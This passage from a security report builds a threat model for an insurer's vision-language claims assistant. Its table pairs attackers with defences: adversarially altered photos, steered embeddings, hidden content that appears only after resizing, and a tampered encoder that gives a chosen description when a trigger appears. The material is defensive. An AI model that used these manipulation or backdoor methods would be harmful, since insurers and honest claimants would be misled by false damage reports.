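For the card's section on vision, OpenAI submitted forbidden requests that combined text and images and measured whether the replies were safe. A model could pass all of these tests and still misdescribe a slightly altered photograph, because a false description of a car, for example, breaks no safety rule. A developer that buys such a model for damage reports will have to run its own tests for such errors.

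### Defences for the insurer's assistant

The table applies these measures to the insurer's possible attackers. The likely results are judgements based on the experiments, since nobody has tested a system exactly like this one.

| Attacker | Likely result | Most useful defences |
|---|---|---|
| Former engineer with every weight | Can test photographs at home until the reply says "severe" | Payment cap, evidence from outside the image, random staff checks |
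| Claimant with the encoder's weights | Can sometimes steer the report, but can't test it on the insurer's language model | Robust encoder, no free previews, payment cap |
| Saboteur with the encoder's weights | Makes most altered photographs produce wrong descriptions | Robust encoder, staff review when checks disagree |
| Claimant with an embedding endpoint | Can steer some embeddings cheaply, with uncertain effect on the report | Separate encoder for the photo search, query limits |
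| Claimant with a substitute encoder | Seldom succeeds at 4/255, more often with larger changes | Uncommon encoder, evidence from outside the image |
| Claimant who knows the resizing routine | Can hide content that appears only in the small image | Show staff both the full-size and the resized image |
| Supplier of a tampered encoder | Can get a chosen description whenever the trigger appears | Trusted publisher, checksum, random staff checks |

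The insurer can introduce a payment cap and random staff checks without knowing which of these attackers it faces. A robust encoder takes longer to adopt and reads number plates and invoices less accurately, so the insurer should first measure how much accuracy it would lose on its own claims.
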